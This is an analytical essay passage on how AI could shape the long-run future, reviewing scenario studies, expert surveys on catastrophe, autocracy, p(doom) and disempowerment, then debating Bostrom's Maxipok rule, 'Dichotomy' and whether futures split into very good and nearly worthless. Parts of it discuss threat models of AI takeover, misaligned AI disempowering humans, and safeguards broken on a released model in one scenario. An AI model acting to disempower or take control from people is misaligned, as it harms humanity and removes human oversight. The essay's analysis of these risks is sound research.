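Many people hold what philosophers call the intuition of neutrality. Michael Plant's 2023 review of William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan for it, that morality is "in favour of making people happy but indifferent about making happy people". Plant criticises MacAskill for dismissing this intuition too quickly. To someone who accepts it, empty galaxies are no loss, and common-sense utopia could be close to the best possible future.

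Rejecting the total view also raises problems. Person-affecting views typically imply that we are never required to create extra people. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley uses imaginary cases in which one person splits into two to argue that these views either face versions of their rivals' problems or are less person-affecting than they seem.

Other shortfalls do not depend on the total view. A person can object to the treatment of suffering digital workers and farmed animals without believing that anyone ought to create more happy lives, because these workers and animals would exist. People who are neutral about extra lives can also regret that those who do exist live less well than they might.

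The choice of view affects what to aim for. In the discussion thread, one reader asks Moorhouse why anyone should aim for a narrow target that he and MacAskill expect humanity to miss. The reader would rather improve society's ability to keep getting better, and accept a very good future that is easier to reach and likely to last. Someone who holds the total view could answer that even a small chance of filling the galaxies with wonderful lives is worth more than a near-certainty of common-sense utopia. There is little reason to take that gamble if one is neutral about extra lives.

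## What scenario studies and surveys say about these outcomes

No society has been through the arrival of advanced AI, so researchers can't use past cases to calculate how likely these outcomes are. Instead, they write scenarios of how events could unfold or ask informed people for probabilities. Both methods cover wars, coups and takeovers much better than futures in which people live well but miss most of what was possible.

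### Three sets of scenarios

In 2023, the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak described five worlds that AI could lead to. If AI progress soon runs out, the result is "AI-Fizzle". If AI keeps improving but civilisation stays recognisable, the result is "Futurama" when things go well and "AI-Dystopia" when they go badly. If AI changes civilisation beyond recognition, the result is either "Singularia", a utopia provided by superintelligent AI, or "Paperclipalypse", where AI wipes out humanity.

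The five worlds are easy to remember, but they leave out most of the outcomes between flourishing and extinction. A future in which people live comfortably under AI rule but have no say would probably have to be classed as Singularia, along with futures in which humanity gets everything it could want. A dictatorship counts as AI-Dystopia whether it lasts for twenty years or for ever. None of the five worlds covers a disaster from which civilisation recovers.

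The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, published a more detailed set of scenarios in 2025. CFG's *The future of AI* presents five scenarios based on whether automated research speeds up AI progress and whether one actor dominates or several compete. Each scenario has two endings.

In the scenario "Plateau", progress slows for lack of good training data, and the leading company bets on one enormous training run. If the run disappoints, investors pull out, but AI becomes a cheap and useful everyday tool. If it succeeds, a rival soon releases a similar model for anyone to download, and researchers break its safeguards. Hackers then use the model to attack shops and town governments, and people stop trusting the news they read online. By 2029, people have better defences but live in a state of "constant vigilance". In "Big AI", a few companies control the systems that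 everyone depends on, and in one ending even governments can't challenge them.

Both of these scenarios stop in 2029, which is too early to tell whether the companies' power is permanent or whether trust will return. CFG's two questions also don't cover how a rich society uses its wealth in the long run, so they can't distinguish a near-best future from a common-sense utopia.

Barak, who works at Harvard and OpenAI, returned to the subject in July 2026 with *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* He assumes that AGI has turned out very badly for the United States or for humanity, and works backwards to possible causes. He sorts them into five families, partly because a measure that protects against one can make another worse:

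- People use AI to cause a catastrophe, for example with a biological weapon.
- AI systems disempower people or harm them on a massive scale.
- A few people take control of a democracy.
- Authoritarian countries come to dominate democratic ones.
- Many smaller problems combine into what Barak calls a "hot mess".

If AGI turns out badly, Barak thinks the most likely explanation is a hot mess. He compares it to the First World War, which nobody intended to become a four-year global conflict. In his example, people blame AI for heavy job losses, and public anger slows data centre construction. Computing power runs short, so companies reserve it for their richest clients. Terrorists then use AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack, and the US government bars the public from new models, leaving only the military and the AI companies using the best systems. China starts its own secret programme,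 and each side hears rumours about the other. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first.

Barak lists six kinds of strain that could combine in this way: safety incidents, inequality, disinformation, sudden swings in policy, poor international cooperation, and nuclear powers that fear losing their edge. To see why combinations matter, suppose that each has a 30% chance of becoming severe, and that disaster requires at least four severe strains at once. If the strains are independent, the chance of disaster is about 7%. Now suppose instead that the world is equally likely to be calm or tense, and that each strain has a 10% chance of becoming severe in a calm world and a 50% chance in a tense one. The chance of disaster rises to about 17%, but someone who studied each strain separately would miss the increase because each still has a 30% chance overall.

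A hot mess is a type of cause that can lead to different outcomes. The war in Barak's example could kill a tenth of humanity and be followed by recovery, or it could leave the winner in permanent control of the world. His list has no family for AI that does what people ask but still leaves them without influence, as in gradual disempowerment. It also omits prosperous futures that fall short of the best, because he set out to explain very bad outcomes. He thinks the years after 2030 will more likely than not be very good for humanity.

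### What a scenario can establish

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a RAND review of methods for forecasting AGI. AI models wrote most of the text under the researchers' direction. The review mostly concerns when AGI will arrive, but its main advice applies equally well to what happens afterwards. Sarma and colleagues want governments to prepare for AI futures the way defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is. They say a scenario deserves attention if it is plausible, if it would matter a great deal, and if people are unprepared for it.

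A good scenario can therefore show that a chain of events makes sense and reveal where preparation is lacking. After reading "Plateau", for instance, a minister might ask who would help a small town if criminals locked all its computers. The answer is useful even if AI never plateaus. The scenario is already wrong about 2026, because it describes AI agents that still get lost in long tasks that year. By the middle of 2026, as Barak mentions, an OpenAI model had refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, with reasoning so long that its summary took up 125 pages.

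Readers can't tell from a scenario how likely it is. Each vivid detail makes the story more convincing but less probable. Barak's example has about eight steps. If each had a 70% chance of following from the one before, the chain would have a chance of about 6%. The chance of some kind of hot mess could still be much higher, because many other chains lead to one.

Counting scenarios doesn't show how likely each outcome is, either. Globaia observes that most of the futures on its map involve people surrendering control, but that share depends on which futures its designers thought of and how finely they divided them. Splitting "egalitarian utopia" into twenty kinds of utopia would raise the share of good futures on the map without making a good future more likely.

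Probabilities have a similar weakness because they are hard to check. A weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain on a hundred days can count how many were wet. Sarma and colleagues point out that AGI forecasting has no such record of settled predictions. They also find that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Nor can a government learn from a 20% forecast whether any particular policy would change that chance. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking what would happen under different conditions, and one large forecasting panel has begun to do so.

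### Forecasts of catastrophe and autocracy

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events), conducted between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Respondents answered several of the questions under two scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

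By the institute's definition, a global catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, which today would mean over 800 million deaths. The median expert gave these answers:

| | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of all catastrophic risk this century | About 30% | About 67% |

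Rapid progress makes such a catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely. Optimists and pessimists agreed that this is because governments and societies would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective measures before one killed a tenth of humanity.

The panel thinks smaller disasters are likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the public only 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. The threshold is low enough that a single train crash caused by faulty AI could meet it without lasting harm to civilisation. The 62% therefore covers possible warning events and does not estimate the chance of any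 long-run outcome.

The question closest to power concentration was about democracy. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, currently classifies two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. Without any assumption about AI, the median expert expected about the same number in 2040. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight will have joined them by then, and a 5% chance that at least three will. Forecasters who gave higher numbers argued that rapid progress would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression.

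This is serious evidence that informed people worry about autocracy, but it doesn't measure permanent control by a small group, since voters or rebels might restore democracy in 2045. The count also gives every country equal weight, although a dictatorship in the United States, which leads in AI, would probably be far more dangerous to the rest of the world than one in Italy. And the forecast covers authoritarian governments of any kind, including those that still depend on human soldiers and officials.

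Whether a few people could dominate through AI depends partly on how many organisations can build the best systems. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, surveyed 350 experts on this question. About 46% expected a few actors to still control the most advanced AI in 2035, and 54% expected it to spread to dozens of states and other groups. Hardly anyone chose an answer in between, although an average of the responses would suggest a moderately concentrated world. CFR suggests that the two groups disagree about whether better AI will keep requiring ever more data and computing power.

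### Five kinds of long-run impact

The research project AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) describes a survey question that covers the whole range of outcomes. Respondents assume that "high-level machine intelligence", roughly meaning machines that outperform humans at every task, will exist at some point. They then divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity. The 2023 figures below come from 2,704 answers reported in *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

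| Long-run impact | Mean, 2022 | Mean, 2023 | Median, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (for example, rapid growth in human flourishing) | 24% | 23% | 10% |
| On balance good | 26% | 29% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 18% | 21% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 17% | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad (for example, human extinction) | 14% | 9% | 5% |

On average, researchers in 2023 gave 68% to the three middle categories. They gave a total of 27% to the two bad ones, a little less than in a much older survey. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported that experts saw about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

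The median of 5% for extremely bad outcomes means that the researcher in the middle of the group gave such an outcome a 5% chance. People often misread it as the share of researchers who expect disaster. Some respondents gave a far higher chance. In 2022, 9% put it at 50% or more, up from 3% in 2016.

The next survey took place in December 2024. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the findings in its subtitle as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Globaia reports that the median researcher in that survey put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, double the 2023 figure, but doesn't say which question this answers. The wording matters because in 2022 AI Impacts asked two differently phrased questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the medians were 5% and 10%.

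The 2024 answers are also two years old, and opinions about AI change quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that its panel had raised its expectations of AI's impact over nine months.

The five categories fit these outcomes only loosely. Common-sense utopia would surely count as extremely good, since it includes rapid growth in human flourishing, yet on some moral views it achieves almost none of the possible value. The 23% for extremely good outcomes is therefore not a forecast of near-best futures. Respondents could put the comfortable population under AI rule in almost any category. One who thinks about health and income might call their situation on balance good, while one who thinks about self-government might call it extremely bad. Permanent dictatorship could go in either of the bad categories, or in a good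 one if the dictator is kind.

*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, an article in Scientific American, criticises AI Impacts for asking about extinction and severe disempowerment at all, and reports critics' complaint that speculation about the future distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination. AI Impacts has defended its methods. To avoid attracting only worried researchers, it paid most respondents and described the topic very broadly in its invitations. These steps reduce one source of bias, but AI researchers still aren't experts on how societies collapse or how dictatorships end.

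O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* Karanam, a co-author, reports that only 3% said they worried most about out-of-control AI threatening human existence, compared with 11% for malicious use, 9% for misinformation and 7% for jobs. Karanam calls this a corrective to media hype about existential risk. But a researcher could give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is happening now. The two surveys don't contradict each other, because this one asked what researchers worry about most and the other asked what they think could happen.

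### What p(doom) leaves unclear

People who quote a p(doom) often don't say what counts as doom or when it would happen. In September 2026, the head of alignment science at Anthropic wrote on X that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing all humans within the next decade. That statement is unusually clear, but *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) restated it as a chance of destruction by 2030, about six years earlier than the original deadline. Shendruk's main objection is that such numbers sound scientific but have no data behind them. That is right if data means a record of past cases, but people can have good reasons for a belief without such a record.

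Estimates of p(doom) also depend on which event counts as doom. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Christiano's warning is about losing control, which people could survive, although the headline calls it a warning of extinction. Suppose someone gives AI takeover a 40% chance and accepts Greenblatt's estimate that a quarter of takeovers would kill everyone. Their p(doom) is 40% if doom means takeover, and 10% if it means extinction through takeover.

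Without a deadline, nobody can compare a p(doom) with other risks. Globaia shows how to do this for forecasts that have one. If P is the chance of disaster over 75 years and p is the chance in each year, then

1 − P = (1 − p)⁷⁵

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and AI experts gave 3%. These correspond to yearly risks of about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 2,500. Globaia compares them with the highest yearly risk of failure tolerated for a single existing dam, which is 1 in 10,000. The experts' figure is about four times that limit. But the conversion assumes that the risk is the same every year, and most of it might come in the few years when AI first surpasses people. The conversion also can't be applied to the 10% from the 2024 survey, because that estimate has no deadline.

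Survey estimates depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people at a Harvard University event, who answered nearly the same question about extinction or severe disempowerment that AI Impacts had asked researchers in 2023. The attendees' median estimate was around 50% before the event, compared with 5% among the researchers. AI progress between the surveys and slight differences in wording may partly explain the gap, but people who attend an event about existential risk are also likely to be worried already.

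### A survey of people who work on existential risk

Even specialists have trouble with the word "disempowerment". In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading figures in the field, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median was 25% and the mean 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%.

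Their comments show that they were not all estimating the same thing. One respondent would not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans were no longer around. Another put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment quite likely, and added that such a future might not be bad. A third took disempowerment to mean that few or none of our values survive, and excluded a deliberate handover to successors who share those values. A fourth asked how much control most people have over their lives today.

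In one possible future, people live happily under AI systems that share most human values. The third respondent would leave this future out of the total, while someone who takes "disempowerment" to mean only the loss of human control would include it. If both gave it a 20% chance and agreed about everything else, their answers to the survey question would differ by 20 percentage points even though their forecasts were the same.

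Respondents to the survey also rated whether people working on existential risk should direct more or fewer resources to various dangers, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled takeover by humans got the highest average, at +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on it. Efforts to make the future better if humanity survives got +0.51. Takeover by misaligned AI got −0.14, mostly because of respondents who expect AGI after 2032. Those who expect it sooner leaned towards more work on misalignment.

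These answers don't mean that the group thinks human coups are likelier than AI takeovers, because a respondent could consider misaligned AI the greatest danger and still think it already gets enough attention. The question was also ambiguous. One critic pointed out that some respondents may have imagined a growing budget, while others imagined a fixed one in which any increase requires a cut elsewhere.

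The same critic called the sample an echo chamber, because the organisers had invited people who largely shared one outlook, given them a reading list with memos on the danger of AI-enabled human takeover, and then reported that leaders in the field wanted more work on it. The organisers answered that attendees' votes soon determined which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably filled in the survey before reading them. Another critic said that important groups were missing or thinly represented, including supporters of a pause in AI development and academic machine-learning researchers. The survey is good evidence that concern about human takeover has grown within one influential community, but it is a very weak estimate of how likely any outcome is.

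### Why the figures cannot form one distribution

For several reasons, these forecasts cannot be combined into a single picture of the future. A 10% chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, a 25% chance of more autocracy, and a 25% chance of extinction or disempowerment do not leave a 40% chance of everything else.

These events overlap, so adding their probabilities would count some outcomes twice. A war in 2038, for example, could both kill a billion people and bring dictators to power in two democracies. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives another example. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI and gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance of catastrophic results by 2030 if the world carries on as usual. "Catastrophic" means something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. At 10% each, the 18 risks add up to 180%, which is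 impossible for a probability. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% if the risks were independent, and 10% if they were all parts of the same catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures imply a chance of only about 15% by 2031 for an event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion. The two groups of experts may disagree, or they may have had different sorts of harm in mind.

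The forecasts also mix events with final states. A catastrophe in 2060 could be followed by full recovery, a permanent dictatorship or slow extinction, so its probability can't be listed alongside theirs as if it were also a final state.

The estimates also rest on different conditions. The 10% and the first 25% are conditional on rapid progress, AI Impacts' question is conditional on machines one day surpassing people at everything, and the Summit's question has no conditions. To remove the condition of rapid progress, one would need to know how likely rapid progress is. The institute had reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance by 2030, but a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), a forum post about the panel, notes that the institute later corrected the wording. The experts had predicted that 23% of panel members would say in 2030 that AI most closely matched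 the rapid scenario. This doesn't establish how likely they thought rapid progress was, because an expert could give that answer if she thought there was a 23% chance that everyone on the panel would choose "rapid", or if she was certain that progress would be moderate but expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" anyway.

Medians need not add up to 100%. For example, if three people are each certain of a different future, the median probability of every future is zero. The medians for the five categories in AI Impacts' 2023 survey add up to only 75%. The means do add up to 100%, and they are the closest thing to an overall distribution in any of these surveys, but they cover only five vague categories and assume that machines surpass people.

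A better survey would ask the same people to divide 100% among mutually exclusive final states on a single date, without assuming that any other event happens first. For example, it could ask how likely humanity is in 2300 to be extinct, alive without influence, under the lasting control of a few people, or governing itself. None of the questions above distinguishes survival without influence from extinction, and none covers a society that has permanently lost the ability to correct its errors. The survey would also need to ask separately how good each outcome would be, since two forecasters could both expect a common-sense utopia but disagree about its value.

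## Whether futures divide into very good and nearly worthless

Researchers who answered AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave, on average, a 68% probability to outcomes between extremely good and extremely bad. But maxipok, Nick Bostrom's well-known rule for setting priorities, makes most sense if almost no outcomes fall between those extremes in value. Under this rule, people who want to do good impartially should "maximize the probability of an 'OK outcome'", which means any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

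*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) argues that safety matters far more than speed, even though every year of delay in settling the universe loses an enormous number of happy lives. If a civilisation could flourish for a billion years, a year's delay loses a billionth of its future. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves a hundredth, as much as avoiding ten million years of delay. Bostrom concluded that for utilitarians who simply add up wellbeing, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

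Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, argues that this reasoning compares preventing catastrophe with speeding up progress and with ordinary good deeds, such as curing a child's blindness, but leaves out other lasting changes in the direction civilisation takes. If Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have, so he only sped up progress. The framers of the US Constitution may have changed its direction, because a different group might have written a very different document, and the one they wrote is now hard to change. Preventing extinction would do far more good than making the future slightly better, but it could also be far harder, so the size of the benefit doesn't settle which to work on.

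Bostrom had already described Maxipok as at best a rule of thumb. In an e-mail that Beckstead published with the post, he added that the concept of existential risk is more useful if likely futures fall "relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad. If they vary continuously, people need a more complicated calculation. He saw some reason to expect two categories, because extinction is all or nothing and many fairly good civilisations might keep improving until they were close to ideal. But he accepted that values and global coordination could vary by degrees, and that the long-run outcome could vary with them.

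### What Dichotomy claims

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi state the two-category view as a precise claim, called Dichotomy, and argue against it. According to Dichotomy, the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the value of the universe will almost certainly be either close to zero or close to some very high value, and nothing we do can move the future out of these two clusters.

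To see how this would justify Maxipok, let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if we avoid it, and count catastrophe as worth nothing. Write b for wasting one's time or money and x for some useful action. The action can do good in two ways:

Existential impact = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b

Trajectory impact = Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

An action has existential impact if it makes catastrophe less likely, and trajectory impact if it makes the future better provided there is no catastrophe. Under MacAskill and Assadi's strict version of Maxipok, any action that does nearly as much good as possible in the highest-stakes decisions must also have nearly the greatest possible existential impact. For example, an action that does 90% of the most good possible might have to achieve at least 88% of the greatest possible existential impact.

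Suppose every possible future is worth either 0 to 1 or 98 to 100, and humanity has an 80% chance of a good one. Lowering the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points adds about 10 to the expected value, while lifting every good future from 98 to 100 adds 1.6. But if people can lower the risk by at most one point, that adds about 1, and improving the good futures is the better choice. So Dichotomy leads to Maxipok only if people can change the risk by a meaningful amount and the differences within each cluster are comparatively small. MacAskill and Assadi grant both assumptions and dispute Dichotomy itself.

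Futures might divide into very good and nearly worthless because civilisations converge on the best future, because value has an upper bound that is easy to get close to, or because the best uses of resources are vastly better than all others. Convergence is doubtful, since even a ruler who learned what is good might not care about it. If goodness has an upper bound but badness does not, human survival could look like a terrible bet.

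### Are the best uses of resources vastly better than the rest?

MacAskill and Assadi call this idea "extremity of the best". They use the word "valorium" for whatever produces the most value per unit of resources. If only pleasure matters, valorium might be the computer that generates the most pleasure per joule. On this view, a civilisation that filled the galaxies with anything else would achieve almost none of the value it could have achieved with valorium, however pleasant its citizens found it.

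Extremity of the best is a claim about our best guess at how efficiently future civilisations will turn resources into value, assuming that humanity doesn't die out soon. It is true if ordinary good uses of resources are, on average, less than a thousandth as efficient as the top uses. Ordinary good uses are those that do some good but are less than 90% as efficient as the 99.9th percentile, while top uses are at least 90% as efficient as the very best. For example, if the top uses average a million units of value per joule, the claim is true only if ordinary good uses average less than 1,000.

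Yet at 5,000, a civilisation without valorium would still achieve only 0.5% of what it could. A gap much smaller than a thousandfold would still make most futures look nearly worthless, so evidence against the precise version is not always evidence against the general idea.

People choose what to make, so the fact that nearly every possible arrangement of matter is worthless doesn't show that the best uses of matter are far better than ordinary ones. Some people will probably try to do as much good as they can, and a few might try to do as much harm. A given amount of energy can power only so much computation, which limits how efficient any use can be. None of this shows how far below that limit ordinary uses would be.

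The evidence comes mostly from human experience. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Dostoevsky thought a few seconds of the bliss connected with his epilepsy were worth ten years of life. If he meant five seconds and meant it literally, the bliss was about 60 million times as good as ordinary life. In one preliminary survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Such large differences within a single life suggest that the best possible experiences could be far better than anything people have felt.

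Research on perception suggests the opposite. The strength of a sensation tends to grow with the logarithm of its physical cause, a pattern called the Weber-Fechner law, and some evidence suggests that pleasure does too. If each tenfold increase in a stimulus adds one step of pleasure, making it a million times stronger adds only six steps. But the law could hold within each kind of pleasure and still allow huge gaps between kinds. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, while holding one baby may be thousands of times as good as eating ice cream.

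A thought experiment from MacAskill and Assadi also counts against extremity of the best. You can choose either ten years in which every moment is as good as the best experiences of your life, or three days of the best possible experience followed by almost ten years that are neither good nor bad. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days, so the three days would be the better choice if the best possible experience were more than about 1,200 times as good as your best so far. Most of us would probably prefer the ten years, or at least hesitate.

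However, nobody can imagine the three days, and people did not evolve to be happy. An animal can die within minutes but can't gain anything as important to its genes in that time, which may be why it is so much easier to cause agony than rapture. Artificial minds might be able to feel joys as intense as our worst pains.

The comparison is even harder if something other than pleasure matters. If only satisfied desires count, it isn't clear whether a being that wants its life a thousand times more than we want ours gains a thousand times as much from it. If appreciating beauty is good in itself, nobody knows how to check whether the deepest possible appreciation is a thousand times better than enjoying a sunset. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, which seems right because the evidence consists of a few writers' memories, an early survey and a choice that people can't properly picture.

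### Resources divided among groups

Even if valorium is a thousand times better than everything else, futures need not fall into two clusters. Suppose one group makes valorium with 30% of the galaxies, while the others build temples and pleasure gardens. The future then achieves about 30% of what was possible. The group's share could be anything from 0% to 100%, and the value of the future would vary roughly in proportion. One person could also divide her own resources, using a fifth to make valorium and keeping the rest for herself.

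People today might be able to influence these shares. If the group with good values ended up with 31% of the galaxies instead of 30%, the future would be about a thirtieth better, even though nobody had prevented a catastrophe. *Beyond Maxipok*, a LessWrong essay that roughly accepts the two clusters, makes an exception for divided futures. It gives them a low probability because the groups could trade, though trade helps little when each group wants every galaxy.

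This objection to Dichotomy also requires the division to last. If conquest is easy, the strongest group may end up with everything, and the future would again be either very good or nearly worthless. MacAskill and Assadi think it plausible that distance would protect even a much weaker group, which could also surround its star systems with dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attackers wanted.

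Wiblin's *War in space* presents AI researcher Beren Millidge's analysis of a war between two galaxies 2.5 million light years apart, fought with the best weapons that known physics allows. Lasers give no warning, but the attackers see each target where it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. They could destroy a planet, whose orbit they can predict, but a habitat that keeps changing course could be anywhere by then. Projectiles travelling at 90% of the speed of light can steer towards a target, but the defenders could see the launch more than 250,000 years before the projectiles arrive, and would only have to nudge them off course.

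Invasion ships have to slow down, and their exhaust reveals them for thousands of years. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) quotes the further problem that they must carry their own braking fuel. If braking takes nine tonnes of fuel for every tonne of ship, the attackers have to launch ten tonnes for each tonne that arrives.

The case is much weaker for neighbouring stars. The nearest star to the sun is about four light years away, so a projectile at the same speed would arrive less than six months after the light from its launch. Wiblin also stresses that only a mature civilisation that has spread out has this advantage, and all of humanity lives on one planet. A division might therefore last between galaxies, but not between neighbouring stars or during the early years of settlement. That could be enough to refute Dichotomy, since nearly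 all the reachable resources are in other galaxies, but only if more than one group survives long enough to settle them.

*Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* argues the opposite, that at the limits of technology no defence can prevent destruction. One group could release self-replicating machines that hunt down every other civilisation. If physics allows it, a group could also trigger vacuum decay, a bubble of destruction that expands at the speed of light. Suppose there are a million independent star systems, each with a one-in-a-billion chance per year of starting such a disaster. The total risk would be about 0.1% a year, so at least one system would almost certainly start a disaster within 10,000 years.

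If so, a galaxy of fully independent groups would end in ruin or come under some common authority. But this authority might only have to forbid a few weapons. AI monitors could travel with every group of settlers and stop them from building these weapons, while leaving them free to use their stars as they liked. The value of the future would then still depend on how the groups had divided the stars.

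### Averaging over uncertain views

MacAskill and Assadi's other general objection is that nobody should be confident about any of this. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that Dichotomy is true. If it is true, the future is equally likely to be worth 0 to 10 or 90 to 100. If it is false, every range of ten points from 0 to 100 is equally likely. Averaging the two views gives a 30% chance of the lowest range, 30% of the highest, and 40% of something in between. The distribution still has two peaks, but a future of middling value is no longer very unlikely.

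Averaging is less simple if much more is at stake on one view than on another. Suppose you give a 90% chance that the best use of resources is 10 times as good as ordinary uses, and a 10% chance that it is 1,000 times as good. The average is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1,000, or 109. Of that, 100 comes from the view you think is probably false, so extremity of the best could dominate your decisions even though you doubt it.

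MacAskill and Assadi answer that this reasoning has no stopping point. If you also give a 1% chance that the best use is 100,000 times as good, that possibility adds 1,000 to the expected value and outweighs the others, and a small chance that it is ten billion times as good would outweigh that. The conclusion then depends entirely on the most extravagant theory. Giving the best possible future the same value on every theory avoids the problem, but philosophers disagree about how to compare value across theories, and about whether such comparisons mean anything.

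The appeal to uncertainty is a good answer to people who are nearly sure of Dichotomy without a strong argument for it. It shows that improving the futures in which humanity survives has a fair chance of mattering, but not that doing so is as valuable as preventing catastrophe.

### Does everything short of extinction wash out?

MacAskill and Assadi use the term persistence scepticism for the view that only extinction has lasting effects, while the effects of wars, dictatorships and changes in moral beliefs fade over millions of years. This view could justify a focus on survival even if futures vary continuously in value. *Beyond Maxipok* compares the future to a landscape in fog. We can foresee almost none of our actions' effects beyond a thousand years or so, but we can be fairly confident that if humanity dies out, it will stay extinct.

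Persistence scepticism, though, supports maximising the chance that some civilisation originating from humans survives, rather than the broader rule of Maxipok. A civilisation that AI systems built after a takeover would also satisfy this narrower rule.

Extinction may not be so distinct an outcome either, because another civilisation might replace ours. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. If none did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. If both chances were 50%, there would be only a 25% chance that our region stayed empty.

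Someone who can't say whether these other civilisations would be better or worse than ours should therefore give preventing human extinction only about a quarter of the value it first seems to have. Valuing it more requires judging that a human civilisation would be better than its replacements, and persistence sceptics think nobody can make such judgements.

MacAskill also expects history to become less changeable, like a roulette ball that bounces unpredictably and then settles in one slot. Advanced AI could help bring this about by removing most of the causes that brought down past regimes. He guesses that the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possibilities spread, will fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than human extinction or AI takeover.

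These are good reasons to reject the claim that the effects of every change fade over time. But a change is worth aiming for only if it is predictably good as well as lasting. Beckstead points out that nobody could have foreseen the lasting effects of Jesus's life. Lasting changes are easiest to judge when they are drastic, such as permanent rule by a sadist, and Maxipok already covers those.

### Replies in defence of Maxipok

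Maxipok is a rule of thumb, so a few exceptions can't refute it. MacAskill and Assadi give the example of a world government that would remove a small risk of extinction but make all later civilisation slightly worse. The example shows that Maxipok can give the wrong answer, but it matters more whether people would do better by following some other rule.

MacAskill and Assadi propose that people work on "grand challenges", events around which our decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. They don't show that people who tried this would achieve more than people who followed Maxipok, so the reply succeeds in defending Maxipok as a rough guide. But it doesn't justify citing Maxipok to dismiss all other work on the long-term future, as Bostrom's four priorities encourage people to do.

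A defender could also say that most lasting mistakes are drastic. Perhaps most lock-ins that rule out the best futures would leave civilisation with less than 10% of the value it could otherwise have had. They would then be existential catastrophes, and under Maxipok we should prevent them. Bostrom made a similar point to Beckstead, that getting permanently stuck in a radically worse state than necessary already counts as an existential catastrophe. MacAskill's work with Moorhouse lends this some support, because the factors in their model multiply, so one bad failure can destroy nearly all the value.

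*Beyond Maxipok* adds that a great future requires many correct decisions. Suppose there are 100 of them. A civilisation that gets each one right 80% of the time has about a 1 in 5 billion chance of getting them all right, while one that gets each right 99.9% of the time has about a 90% chance. Nearly all the great futures would then belong to civilisations with a very reliable way of making decisions. The essay concludes that people should try both to make such reliable decision-making more likely and to avoid catastrophe in the foreseeable future.

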